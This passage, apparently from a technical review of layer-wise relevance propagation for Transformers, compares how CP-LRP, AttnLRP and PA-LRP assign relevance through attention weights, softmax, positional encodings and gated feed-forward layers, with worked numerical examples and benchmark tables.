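In higher layers, a token's vector contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore multiplies matrices of layer-wise contributions to estimate what fraction of each vector comes from each input token. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the score of the word "time". If the input word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution to the score is 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6.

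These fractions are the same whichever word is being explained, whereas CP-LRP carries the relevance of that particular word through every layer. ALTI-Logit also does not divide the feed-forward contributions among the tokens, so the tokens' shares add up to the score only when those contributions are included.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether explanations of grammatical choices, such as "has" over "have", mark the word that determines the right form. ALTI-Logit did so more reliably than methods based on gradients or on removing words. Arras and colleagues later found that the test's subject labels were faulty because they marked the first subject in the sentence even if the verb belonged to another. On their own benchmark with correct labels, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small instead of about 0.60 (1 means the right word always ranks first).

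An explanation that treats attention weights as constants can still be much better than the weights alone if it also uses the values. One test used 508 German–English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. In a six-layer translation model, the attention weights alone disagreed with these alignments at an error rate of 48.6%. Using the same weights to scale the transformed source vectors, then measuring how much each scaled vector added to the score of the translated word, lowered the error rate to 26.0%.

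### Vision Transformers and attribution graphs

*DAVE* (2026), by Wróbel and colleagues, treats attention weights as constants in vision Transformers. Its forward pass computes the attention weights and normalisation statistics from a detached copy of each layer's input, so no gradient flows through them. DAVE also averages over transformed versions of the image, which suppresses the grid pattern that dividing the image into patches can leave in a heatmap.

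*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward attribution as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. At an attention block, an "oracle" supplies the actual attention weights, and relevance passes only through the values. On a vision Transformer, this value-only version scored 0.711 for localisation, compared with 0.624 when the full gradient passed through the attention block. The comparison used the settings that had given the best localisation, which may favour the value-only version.

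Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025), which trace how features inside a language model combine to produce an output, also hold the attention patterns fixed. They can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from. In later work, Anthropic tries to explain the attention patterns.

### A head that copies

Some attention heads matter mainly because of which tokens they attend to. Ferrando and colleagues mention induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the context and copy the token that followed it. For example, a model could use such a head to continue "red 7 blue 4 red" with 7.

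The head's query comes from the last "red". An earlier layer has copied the colour before each number into that number's key. A matching colour gives a logit of ln 9 and any other colour gives 0, so the attention weights are 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "4". The colour words get practically no weight. The explained score is the evidence for 7 minus the evidence for 4. For this score, "7" has a value of 1, "4" has a value of −1, and any other number has a value of 0. The output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

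| Word | Relevance under the AH-rule | Replacement | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (first) | 0 | blue | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 9 | −0.1 |
| blue | 0 | red | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| red (last) | 0 | blue | −0.8 |

The relevance of each of the two numbers equals the drop in the score when another number replaces it. The colours get zero relevance, although changing any one of them wipes out or reverses the prediction. In a full model, the last "red" could still receive relevance through its skip connection or other heads, but not for its role in this match.

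With equal weights, the head would output 0, so the entire score of 0.8 depends on the match between the colours. The AH-rule conserves relevance by crediting that effect to the numbers, so the total does not show that anything is missing.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows the same gap in a trained LSTM. The network learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of events in a task where an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. It used the moneybag to open the input gate of a coin counter. Under signal-take-all, the coins received relevance and the moneybag received none. When the gates were given a share, the moneybag and the moves leading to it also received relevance. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses such explanations to assign delayed rewards to earlier actions, warns that a network may use gates that receive no relevance,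 which can lead to inconsistencies.

Some benchmarks cannot detect the omission. In one task, Ferrando and colleagues use sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the answer is "Evelyn". They count only the "Evelyn" in the prompt as evidence. But the answer also depends on the second "Lee", because replacing it with "Evelyn" would change the answer to "Lee". An explanation that gives the second "Lee" no relevance can still get a perfect score.

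### The case for leaving the weights out

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* defends the omission on the grounds that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. On this view, the last "red" only determines which token the head copies from, and the answer comes from "7". This reasonably explains what the head copied, but explaining why the model answered 7 instead of 4 also requires the colours. The moneybag example also shows that a trained network doesn't have to keep control and information separate.

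*Playing the Network Backward* makes the narrower claim that a method that treats attention weights as constants explains the network conditioned on the attention pattern it produced. This claim is accurate. The AH-rule is therefore suitable for finding which content supported a prediction, but zero relevance under CP-LRP is not evidence that a token had no effect.

Treating attention weights as constants also avoids the doubling at products and the unstable division at the softmax, and detaching them takes one change to the code. In the LSTM experiments, giving gates an equal share identified the moneybag but did hardly better than chance on sentiment. A rule that passes relevance through the attention weights therefore also has to divide it sensibly between the weights and the values.

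## Propagating relevance through attention weights

AttnLRP propagates relevance to the attention weights as well as to the values, and from the weights to the queries and keys. A token can then receive relevance for attracting attention or for directing it. The method needs rules for the softmax and for products of two computed quantities.

### Equal shares in a product

For a product of N factors, Achtibat and colleagues give every factor the same share of the relevance R:

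R(x_i) = R / N

They call this the uniform rule. One of their two derivations uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one changes the payoff, and averages each player's changes over all possible orders. Here the players are the factors, and a factor counts as zero until it is added. The product therefore stays at zero until the last factor is added, and that factor is credited with the whole product. With N factors, each comes last in 1/N of the orders, so its average is 1/N of the product. In 0.25 · (−2) = −0.5, both factors get −0.25.

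The other derivation uses a Taylor expansion at the current input. Each factor's term, its value times the derivative, equals the whole product, so the N terms add up to N times the product. A negative constant in the expansion corrects the excess. Spreading this constant equally over the factors gives each factor 1/N of the product, and so does dropping it and rescaling the terms.

The Shapley argument depends on zero being the right baseline, which is doubtful for attention weights. A softmax never outputs zero, and a head with equal attention scores for two tokens gives each a weight of 0.5. The table applies weight baselines of 0 and 0.5 to the example head from the previous sections, which has attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, values 2 and −2, and an output and relevance of 1. The baseline for the values is zero in both rows.

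| Baseline for the weights | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

Both rows add up to 1, but they give the second weight relevance of opposite signs. Compared with no attention, a weight of 0.25 on a harmful value lowers the output. Compared with equal attention, the head has halved the weight on that value, which raises the output. The uniform rule always uses no attention as its baseline.

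Equal division is older than AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues point out that a similar rule existed for customised LSTMs. In the addition test on ordinary LSTMs, that rule did much worse than giving all the relevance to the signal. Equal division also makes the shares depend on the order of multiplication. If three numbers are multiplied in two steps, the one multiplied last gets 1/2 of the relevance and the other two get 1/4 each.

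### The rule for matrix products

Feature r of a head's output for query j is y_jr = Σ_i p_ij v_ir, where p_ij is an attention weight and v_ir is a feature of a value. Achtibat and colleagues divide its relevance in two steps. They first treat the summands p_ij v_ir as the inputs of a linear layer whose weights are all 1, and apply the ε-rule. They then halve each summand's relevance between its two factors. An attention weight takes part in every feature of the output, and a value takes part in the outputs for all queries, so each adds up what it receives:

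R(p_ij) = Σ_r p_ij v_ir / (2 y_jr + ε) · R(y_jr)

R(v_ir) = Σ_j p_ij v_ir / (2 y_jr + ε) · R(y_jr)

Here ε takes the sign of y_jr. The 2 in the denominator comes from the halving and prevents the doubling that results from applying the ε-rule to each factor separately. The rescaling by Chefer and colleagues gives the same numbers for this product.

In the numerical head, the summands are 1.5 and −0.5, so AttnLRP assigns 0.75 and −0.25 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. For the same incoming relevance, AttnLRP always assigns a value half of what CP-LRP does, and the other half goes to the attention weights.

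### The softmax rule

The relevance of the attention weights now has to reach the logits. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax at the current input. For a single query, with logits s_i and attention weights p_i, the derivatives are

∂p_j/∂s_i = p_j (δ_ij − p_i)

where δ_ij is again 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first-order expansion is

p_j = Σ_i p_j (δ_ij − p_i) s_i + b_j

where b_j is whatever the linear terms leave over. Each logit gets relevance in proportion to its term, and b_j keeps the rest. Dividing the term for logit i by p_j and multiplying by R(p_j) gives the message s_i (δ_ij − p_i) R(p_j). Adding up the messages from all the attention weights gives the softmax rule:

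R(s_i) = s_i (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_j R(p_j))

The expression in parentheses compares the relevance of a token's attention weight with the share it would have if relevance followed the weights. For a head with one feature, inserting the matrix-product rule turns it into

p_i (v_i − y) · R(y) / (2y)

When R(y) and y have the same sign, this is positive for tokens whose value is above the head's output and negative for tokens whose value is below it. The output is a weighted average of the values, so moving attention to a token with an above-average value raises it.

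In the numerical head, the attention weights have relevances of 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. The first logit is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so it receives 1.10 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.5) ≈ 0.41. The second logit is zero, so it receives none. The constant terms absorb the remaining 0.09 of the 0.5.

Multiplying by s_i also prevents the explosions that earlier variants could cause. A logit of zero always has zero relevance, so the ε-rule in the layer below never divides a non-zero amount by zero.

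### Dividing the logits between queries and keys

A logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so the same rule for matrix products applies, and half of the relevance goes to the query and half to the key. In the numerical example, the query and the first key each receive 0.206, and the second key receives zero.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
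| Gradient×Input | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.824 | 0 | 0.824 | 2.648 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.206 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.912 |

AttnLRP assigns the values half the relevance that Gradient×Input does, and the keys and the query a quarter. AttnLRP halves relevance at each product, and relevance passes through one product to reach the values but two to reach the keys and the query. The softmax rule introduces no further difference.

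### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but it changes the relevance of the logits:

| Added to both logits | Logits | Relevance of logit 1 | Relevance of logit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 and −1 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.10 and 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.10 and 1 | 0.79 | −0.38 | 0.41 |

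The total stays the same because the expressions in parentheses, 0.375 and −0.375 here, always add up to zero. But the second logit's relevance can be positive, zero or negative even though the head's behavior doesn't change. The rule measures each logit against zero, which has no special meaning for a logit, just as it has none for a pixel.

The relevance of a single logit therefore cannot show whether attention to a token helped the prediction. The expression in parentheses is more informative. For the second token it is −0.375 in every row, which correctly indicates that more attention to this token would lower the output. Dividing a logit's relevance by the logit, if it is not zero, recovers this value from a finished explanation.

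This problem affects the keys more than the query. The query's relevance is 0.206 in all three rows because each of its features sums contributions from all the tokens, and the constant cancels in that sum. The keys' relevance also totals 0.206, but the split between them changes from row to row. If the shift comes from the keys, they get 0.02 and 0.19 in the first row, 0.21 and 0 in the second, and 0.39 and −0.19 in the third. Comparing the relevance of whole queries is therefore safer than ranking tokens by the relevance of their keys.

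A real network can produce such a shift through the bias of its key layer, which adds the same vector to every key. Two networks that differ only in this bias compute the same function but assign different relevances to their keys. The difference disappears one layer down, because the bias absorbs the relevance that belongs to the shift. In the third row, the token vectors below the key layer would again receive 0.206 and 0 through the keys. If the shift instead comes from a feature that all the token vectors share, no bias absorbs its relevance, and the shift affects the tokens' relevance.

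The same ambiguity affects the scores that a language model assigns to possible next words, because the final softmax also ignores constant shifts. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for a software package that implements AttnLRP, GPT-2 mostly produces negative scores, which can flip the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. The tutorial suggests starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen word and −1/N at each of the other words, where N is the size of the vocabulary. This explains roughly how far the word's score exceeds the average, a difference that a constant shift hardly affects. Explaining the softmax output would weight the other words by their probabilities instead of equally, although the tutorial calls the two approaches equivalent. The tutorial also says that no official benchmark supports its suggestion yet.

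Achtibat and colleagues present relevance inside the attention block as an advantage over CP-LRP, but their main demonstration of hidden-layer explanations uses feed-forward neurons. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and they used AttnLRP to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron related to sweets, the model continued with a candy store. This shows that the neurons they found influence the output, but it doesn't test the relevance of queries or keys. CP-LRP can also assign relevance to feed-forward neurons.

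### The dispute over the softmax's constant term

Ali and colleagues want every component of a Transformer to conserve relevance, so that no attention head counts for too much or too little. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for functions that output zero when all their inputs are zero, such as RMSNorm and matrix products. They make an exception for the softmax because it sets every attention weight to 1/N when all N logits are zero. They think the relevance of this default value belongs to a hidden bias instead of the logits.

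This is a good argument for letting a bias absorb some relevance, but it does not justify the amount. Solving the expansion for its constant term gives

b_i = p_i (1 − s_i + Σ_m p_m s_m)

When all logits are equal, the constant term is 1/N, as the argument requires. In the numerical head, it is 0.54 for the first weight and 0.46 for the second, close to the default of 0.5. But if the attention weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the constant terms are 0.94 and 0.06. The bias then absorbs about 95% of the first weight's relevance, although equal attention would explain only about half of that weight. Most of what the bias absorbs is error from approximating a flat part of the softmax curve with a linear function.

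The constant also depends on the logits, unlike an ordinary bias, which is the same for every input. Some of the relevance the constant absorbs is therefore due to the input.

How much relevance a head loses follows from the covariance between its logits and values, the same quantity that breaks conservation under Gradient×Input. If a head has one feature and its relevance equals its output y, the amounts that reach the values, keys and query add up to

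Gradient×Input: y + 2 Cov(s, v)

AttnLRP: ½ (y + Cov(s, v))

CP-LRP always gives y. The table compares the totals for several heads with two tokens, where the second logit is always zero.

| Attention weights | Values | Output | Gradient×Input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 and −2 | 1 | 2.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 and 5 | 3.5 | 2.68 | 1.54 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 and −5 | 0.25 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
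| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2 and −2 | 1.96 | 2.32 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The head in the numerical example loses little relevance, but only because of the particular numbers used. In the third row, the total relevance more than triples, so the hidden bias adds relevance instead of absorbing it. In the last row, the head averages two values and loses half of its relevance. Ali and colleagues' worry that some heads count for too much or too little therefore also applies to AttnLRP, although the covariance has a quarter of the weight it has under Gradient×Input.

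In a later description of AttnLRP, You et al. write that its rules for products and for the softmax together "conserve relevance locally". The product rules do, apart from the effect of ε, but the softmax rule does not. Arras et al. state this correctly and defend the loss of relevance with the same comparison to a bias.

The difference also matters for checking an implementation. Arras and colleagues recommend setting all of a model's biases to zero and testing whether the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score. This works for CP-LRP. With AttnLRP, the sum will usually differ from the score even if the code is correct, because the softmax's hidden bias can't be set to zero.

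Conservation alone cannot settle the dispute, since CP-LRP conserves relevance in the copying head of the previous section while giving the colours nothing.

### Heads that are almost certain

The copying head attends to "7" because the colour stored in its key matches the last "red". The first row of the table shows the head unchanged, and the second shows it with a stronger match.

| Attention weights | Output | Value of "7" | Value of "4" | Key of "7" | Query | Absorbed |
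|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.495 | −0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

AttnLRP gives relevance to the match, which CP-LRP cannot do. The query's share goes to the last "red", and the key's share can propagate back to the first. But these amounts are small compared with the drops from replacing a "red" with "blue", which are 0.8 for the first "red" and 1.6 for the last. The key of "4" gets no relevance because its logit is zero, even though changing "blue" to "red" would also eliminate the prediction.

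The mismatch is larger in the second row, where the output depends even more on the colours but their relevance falls to less than a quarter. Once a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the logits hardly affect the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero and the bias absorbs almost all the relevance. Low relevance on a query or key can therefore mean either that the match did not matter or that it was strong enough to saturate the softmax.

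Achtibat and colleagues consider this saturation harmless inside attention because relevance still reaches the values, as in CP-LRP. However, the values receive only half as much relevance as under CP-LRP. A highly saturated head therefore counts for about half as much as a skip connection that contributes the same amount to the next layer.

They see a problem when a softmax's output is not multiplied by values, as when it produces class probabilities. If one class has a probability near 1 and holds all the relevance, the softmax rule passes on almost none of it. They suggest making the probabilities less extreme by dividing the class scores by a larger number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. They did not test this, because their experiments always explain the score before the final softmax.

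### Two objections to the softmax rule

You and colleagues suspect that the softmax rule causes two errors. The first occurs when logits are equal, which produces equal attention weights by default rather than because of evidence in the input. They say that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, although removing an input whose features are close to zero would change almost nothing. The second occurs when logits are large and similar, so the attention weights look flat. They argue that the local derivatives then carry little information and miss the large effect of removing an input.

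We can test both claims on a head with two equal logits and values of 3 and 1. Its output and relevance are both 2. The last two columns show how much the output falls when we set one logit to zero.

| Both logits | Relevance of logit 1 | Relevance of logit 2 | Drop without logit 1 | Drop without logit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

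The first objection does not fit AttnLRP's formula. When all the logits are zero, none of them gets any relevance, and when they are equal but not zero, they get relevances of opposite sign that cancel. The objection fits the earlier variant by Voita, Sennrich and Titov better, because that variant spreads the constant term equally over the logits. AttnLRP has a different weakness when the logits are equal. The attention weights then contain no information about the input, so the values should get all the relevance of the average, but AttnLRP gives them only half and loses the other half, as the last row of the table of totals shows.

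The approximation does fail, but not in the way the second objection describes. The derivatives of the softmax depend only on the attention weights, not on the size of the logits, and for two tokens they are largest when the weights are equal. The rule distinguishes the two logits and gets both signs right. It fails because it multiplies the derivative by the logit, so the relevance keeps growing with the logit while the actual effect levels off at 1. At logits of 10, the relevance is two and a half times the effect. With hundreds of tokens, each token's relevance would be small but would still exceed its effect by a similar factor.

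You et al. present both errors as hypotheses and do not test them separately. Their experiments compare AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the softmax and gives the values twice as much relevance as AttnLRP does. As they acknowledge, a gap between the two methods reflects both changes.

Even Achtibat and colleagues do not always recommend the softmax rule. For vision Transformers, they describe a version that keeps only positive contributions, which can make explanations more faithful but takes longer to compute. When speed matters, they advise skipping the softmax as CP-LRP does, because the softmax adds gradient noise and the two methods differ very little on standard vision models. Their argument for the softmax rule is therefore based mainly on language models.

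### Half-detached products

AttnLRP's original software replaced the backward pass of every layer with explicit relevance formulas. Arras and colleagues found a simpler way, which extends the detaching trick used for CP-LRP. They replace a product z = a · b with

ẑ = 0.5 · a · b + [0.5 · a · b]_detached

The value is the same as before, but only the first half passes on a gradient. The derivative with respect to a is therefore 0.5 · b instead of b. Multiplying by a and by the gradient that arrives from above gives

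R(a) = a · 0.5 · b · ∂f/∂ẑ = 0.5 · ẑ · ∂f/∂ẑ = 0.5 · R(ẑ)

The same holds for b, so this is the uniform rule for two factors. The trick works on whole matrices, so only two lines in an attention block need to change, one for the product of weights and values and one for the product of queries and keys.

The softmax needs no change because its rule is ordinary Gradient×Input. Arras and colleagues prove this, and it also follows from the derivation above, since the rule and Gradient×Input both use the derivatives at the current input. AttnLRP is therefore Gradient×Input with half-detached products and the same detached normalisation scales and activation fractions as CP-LRP. CP-LRP differs only in detaching the attention weights completely.

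Arras and colleagues timed their version against the original software on the first 1,000 sentences of their grammar benchmark, using two types of GPU. The median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. Their version is faster because it lets PyTorch compute ordinary gradients instead of dividing relevance explicitly at every layer.

LXT, the original software, has since adopted the gradient version. Its package description, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, recommends this version to most users, credits it to Arras and colleagues, and reserves the explicit version for studying the mathematics. LXT's tutorial calls the two versions identical, which is true except for the small amounts that the stabilisers absorb in the explicit version.

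Memory is often a tighter limit than time for long texts, because a backward pass needs the activations of every layer. Achtibat and colleagues note that AttnLRP works with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest. Computing an explanation then takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and by their estimate memory use grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

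## Positional encodings, gated feed-forward layers and expert routing

The rules that Achtibat and colleagues designed for products and for the softmax also apply outside attention. Most current language models multiply two computed signals in their feed-forward layers, and some use a softmax to weight the sub-networks that process a token. Transformers also need information about token order, which raises the question of how much relevance a token's position should get.

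### Where position enters a Transformer

Attention ignores word order unless the model adds information about position. Without that information, each word would have the same query, key and value in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", so the heads would compute the same averages. Many language models still get some information about order because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The table lists four common ways to encode position.

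| Encoding | What the model does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Adds a trained vector for each position to the token's vector | At the input |
| Sinusoidal | Adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines | At the input |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position | In every attention layer |
| ALiBi | Adds a term proportional to distance to each logit | In every attention layer |

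In a sinusoidal encoding with D features, position i has the entries sin(i / 10000^(2d/D)) and cos(i / 10000^(2d/D)) for d = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first entries change quickly from one position to the next, and the last ones change slowly.

A rotary encoding groups the features of queries and keys into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the angle for one pair is 30° per position, and a query and a key both start as (1, 0). A key at position 3 turns by 90° and a query at position 5 by 150°, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. The dot product stays at 0.5 if both tokens move ten places along, because it depends only on the distance between them. LLaMa, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encodings.

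### Relevance for content and relevance for place

With a learned or sinusoidal positional encoding, the first layer receives the sum z_i = E_i + P_i, where the embedding E_i represents the token's content and P_i represents its position. Replacing "dog" with "cat" in the sentence above would change only E_i, and moving "dog" to the end would change only its positional vector.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods for Transformers keep only the relevance of E_i and so break conservation. They instead divide the relevance of the sum with the ε-rule, separately for each feature:

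R(P_i) = P_i / (E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)

When a positional encoding is added to a token embedding, relevance is split between them in proportion to their values, as at a skip connection. If a feature has an embedding value of 3, a positional value of 1 and a relevance of 2, the embedding receives 1.5 and the positional encoding receives 0.5. Sinusoidal encodings need no further rule because their values are fixed for each position.

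In DeiT, an image Transformer with learned positional encodings, position received 16.75% of the total relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one. An explanation that reports only the embeddings' relevance omits these shares. Whether this violates conservation depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the sum z_i, no relevance is lost, but each token's score combines the relevance of its content and position. Treating E_i alone as the input means that P_i absorbs relevance, as a bias would.

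### Rotary encodings and ALiBi

Rotary encodings have no positional vector to receive relevance. The usual approach treats the rotation as a linear layer with fixed weights, so all the relevance passes to the unrotated query or key. PA-LRP, a method by Bakish and colleagues, treats the rotation matrix as an input too and applies AttnLRP's rule for matrix products, which assigns the matrix half the relevance of a token's rotated query and half that of its rotated key. PA-LRP stores this positional relevance separately at each layer instead of passing it further down. A token's final score is the sum of only the positive entries of its content relevance and of its positional relevance from every layer.

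The rule assigns the rotation half of the relevance of each query and key, even when the rotation has no effect. At position 0, for example, the angle is zero and the matrix leaves the query unchanged but still receives half of its relevance. Until the last step discards negative entries, a token's positional relevance is half the relevance of its rotated queries and keys. In higher layers, those queries and keys also contain information that attention moved there from other tokens, so the score measures how much the attention computations at that token mattered, not only the effect of its position.

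The paper's claim that these rules conserve relevance is also doubtful. The proof assumes that the standard rules already pass the full score back to the embeddings, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not. Even if they did, conserving the total would require reducing the content's share to make room for positional relevance. Discarding negative entries changes the total in any case.

For ALiBi, Bakish and colleagues divide the logit's relevance in proportion between its content part and its distance term. They then divide the distance term's relevance between the two positions, i and j, by applying the ε-rule to the difference i − j. For neighbouring tokens at positions 2 and 1, one unit of relevance becomes 2 and −1. For neighbours at 101 and 100 it becomes 101 and −100, although ALiBi treats the two pairs identically. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, so its shares add up to 3 and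 201 units.)

One example meant to show that ignoring position can mislead is a head with ALiBi in which the queries and keys are zero and both tokens have the same constant value. The standard rules give both tokens zero relevance, although the output depends on the distance between them. But the example leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to 1, so the head would output the same constant at any distance. A better example is a head that always attends to the previous token. CP-LRP gives that token relevance for its value but none for its position, although moving it would change the output.

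### Tests of positional relevance

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a version that uses only positional relevance. The table shows results for adding tokens in order of relevance. AUAC is the area under the curve of the model's activation (higher is better), and AU-MSE is the area under the curve of the squared error (lower is better).

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
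|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | AUAC | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | AU-MSE | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews | AUAC | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | AU-MSE | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice | AUAC | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | AU-MSE | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, next word | AUAC | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | AU-MSE | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

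PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in every row, though only slightly on next-word prediction. PA-LRP reduced the error on Tiny-LLaMa by 39%; the 51% improvement that the paper reports is for the position-only version. When tokens were removed instead, AttnLRP had a slightly lower error on Tiny-LLaMa, and PA-LRP did better in all the other comparisons.

Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues find surprising. Their rotary rule makes the result less surprising, because a token whose queries and keys have high relevance also gets high positional relevance.

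A bigger doubt is that much of the improvement may come from how the method adds up relevance across layers, not from including position. In their ablation on LLaMa 2-7B, removing the separate positive sums for each layer lowered the AUAC from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. This reduced version also did worse than AttnLRP on both measures when tokens were removed, and better only on AU-MSE when they were added.

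The image tests use positional encodings that enter at the input, so the problems of the rotary rule don't arise. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, PA-LRP's score for the predicted class was 2.8 to 6.3 points higher than AttnLRP's, depending on the size of the DeiT model. When the most relevant were removed first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. PA-LRP's heatmaps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, improving pixel accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance captures broader regions and spatial structure. In their examples, it covers whole objects where AttnLRP marks a few patches.

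### A gated product by hand

The feed-forward layers of LLaMa and many other language models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear projections of the same token vector after applying SiLU to one of them:

FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

In a gated feed-forward layer, the factor with the SiLU is the gate and the other factor is the signal. LRP can treat the gate as a constant, as in LSTMs, so that all the relevance goes to the signal, or it can use the uniform rule to split the relevance equally between the two.

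Suppose a hidden neuron's gate depends only on the feature x₁ = 2, with weight 1, and its signal depends only on x₂ = 1, with weight 3. The gate is SiLU(2) = 1.76 and the signal is 3, so the neuron's output is 5.28. Let its relevance also be 5.28.

| Method | To x₁, through the gate | To x₂, through the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| All to the signal | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
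| Equal division | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Leave-one-out score | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so neither should be assigned all the relevance. The choice of rule matters less when the gate and the signal depend on the same features. If both depend only on x₁, then x₁ receives all 5.28 units under either rule.

In the LSTM experiments, dividing relevance equally between the gate and the signal did much worse than assigning all of it to the signal. But an LSTM gate never exceeds 1, whereas SiLU has no upper limit. For large positive inputs, SiLU nearly returns the input itself (SiLU(5) is 4.97), so a SwiGLU neuron approximately multiplies two linear outputs, neither of which is clearly the signal. Equal division is therefore more plausible for SwiGLU than for an LSTM.

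### The precedent in Mamba

*MambaLRP* had already used equal division for a gate of this kind. It explains Mamba, a state space model that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state h_t:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The matrices A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, so the model can keep some tokens in its state and ignore others. Mamba then multiplies y_t by a gate, the SiLU of another linear projection.

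*MambaLRP* holds A_t, B_t and C_t constant, so relevance flows only through the content that the state carries. For the gate, it instead detaches half of the product, a method that Arras and colleagues later used in attention. Detaching the whole gate would also conserve relevance, but *MambaLRP* argues that the half-detached version better preserves the direction of the gradient, and reports that it performed better in its own comparison.

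The table shows the scores when one component goes back to the ordinary gradient. Each score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and one for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Component without its rule | Film-review sentences | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| State space matrices | 0.577 | 0.144 |

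Without the gate's rule, each gated product doubles the relevance that passes through it, which gives the block too much weight compared with its skip connection. The ablation therefore shows that correcting the doubling helps, but not which correction is best. The rule for the state space matrices matters far more. On ImageNet, the complete method also did much better than both LRP with only the LN-rule for normalisation (2.548) and the best attention-based method (2.676).

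Holding the matrices constant has the same limitation as holding attention weights constant in CP-LRP. A token that makes Mamba store or discard another token gets no relevance for doing so. *MambaLRP* still located a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences, but that task has a single obvious piece of evidence, which the model has to copy.

### Equal division in language models

Later work, including methods that handle attention differently, applied equal division to the gates of Transformers. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the internal components behind a model's behaviour, applies equal division in Qwen2 and Gemma2-2B. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated products, so equal division does not apply to them. *RelP* uses no special rule for attention and lets the ordinary gradient through.

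Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combine equal division at the gates of Llama 3.1 8B with constant attention weights. They used the relevance of individual feed-forward neurons to find those that determine whether a verb is singular or plural. To test a selection, they set all other neurons to their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. They ran this test on the original model, not the one with detached parts, and about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. The method also needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients, and one backward pass instead of ten. The comparison did not isolate the gate rule, so these results support the rules only as a set.

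### What a router can receive

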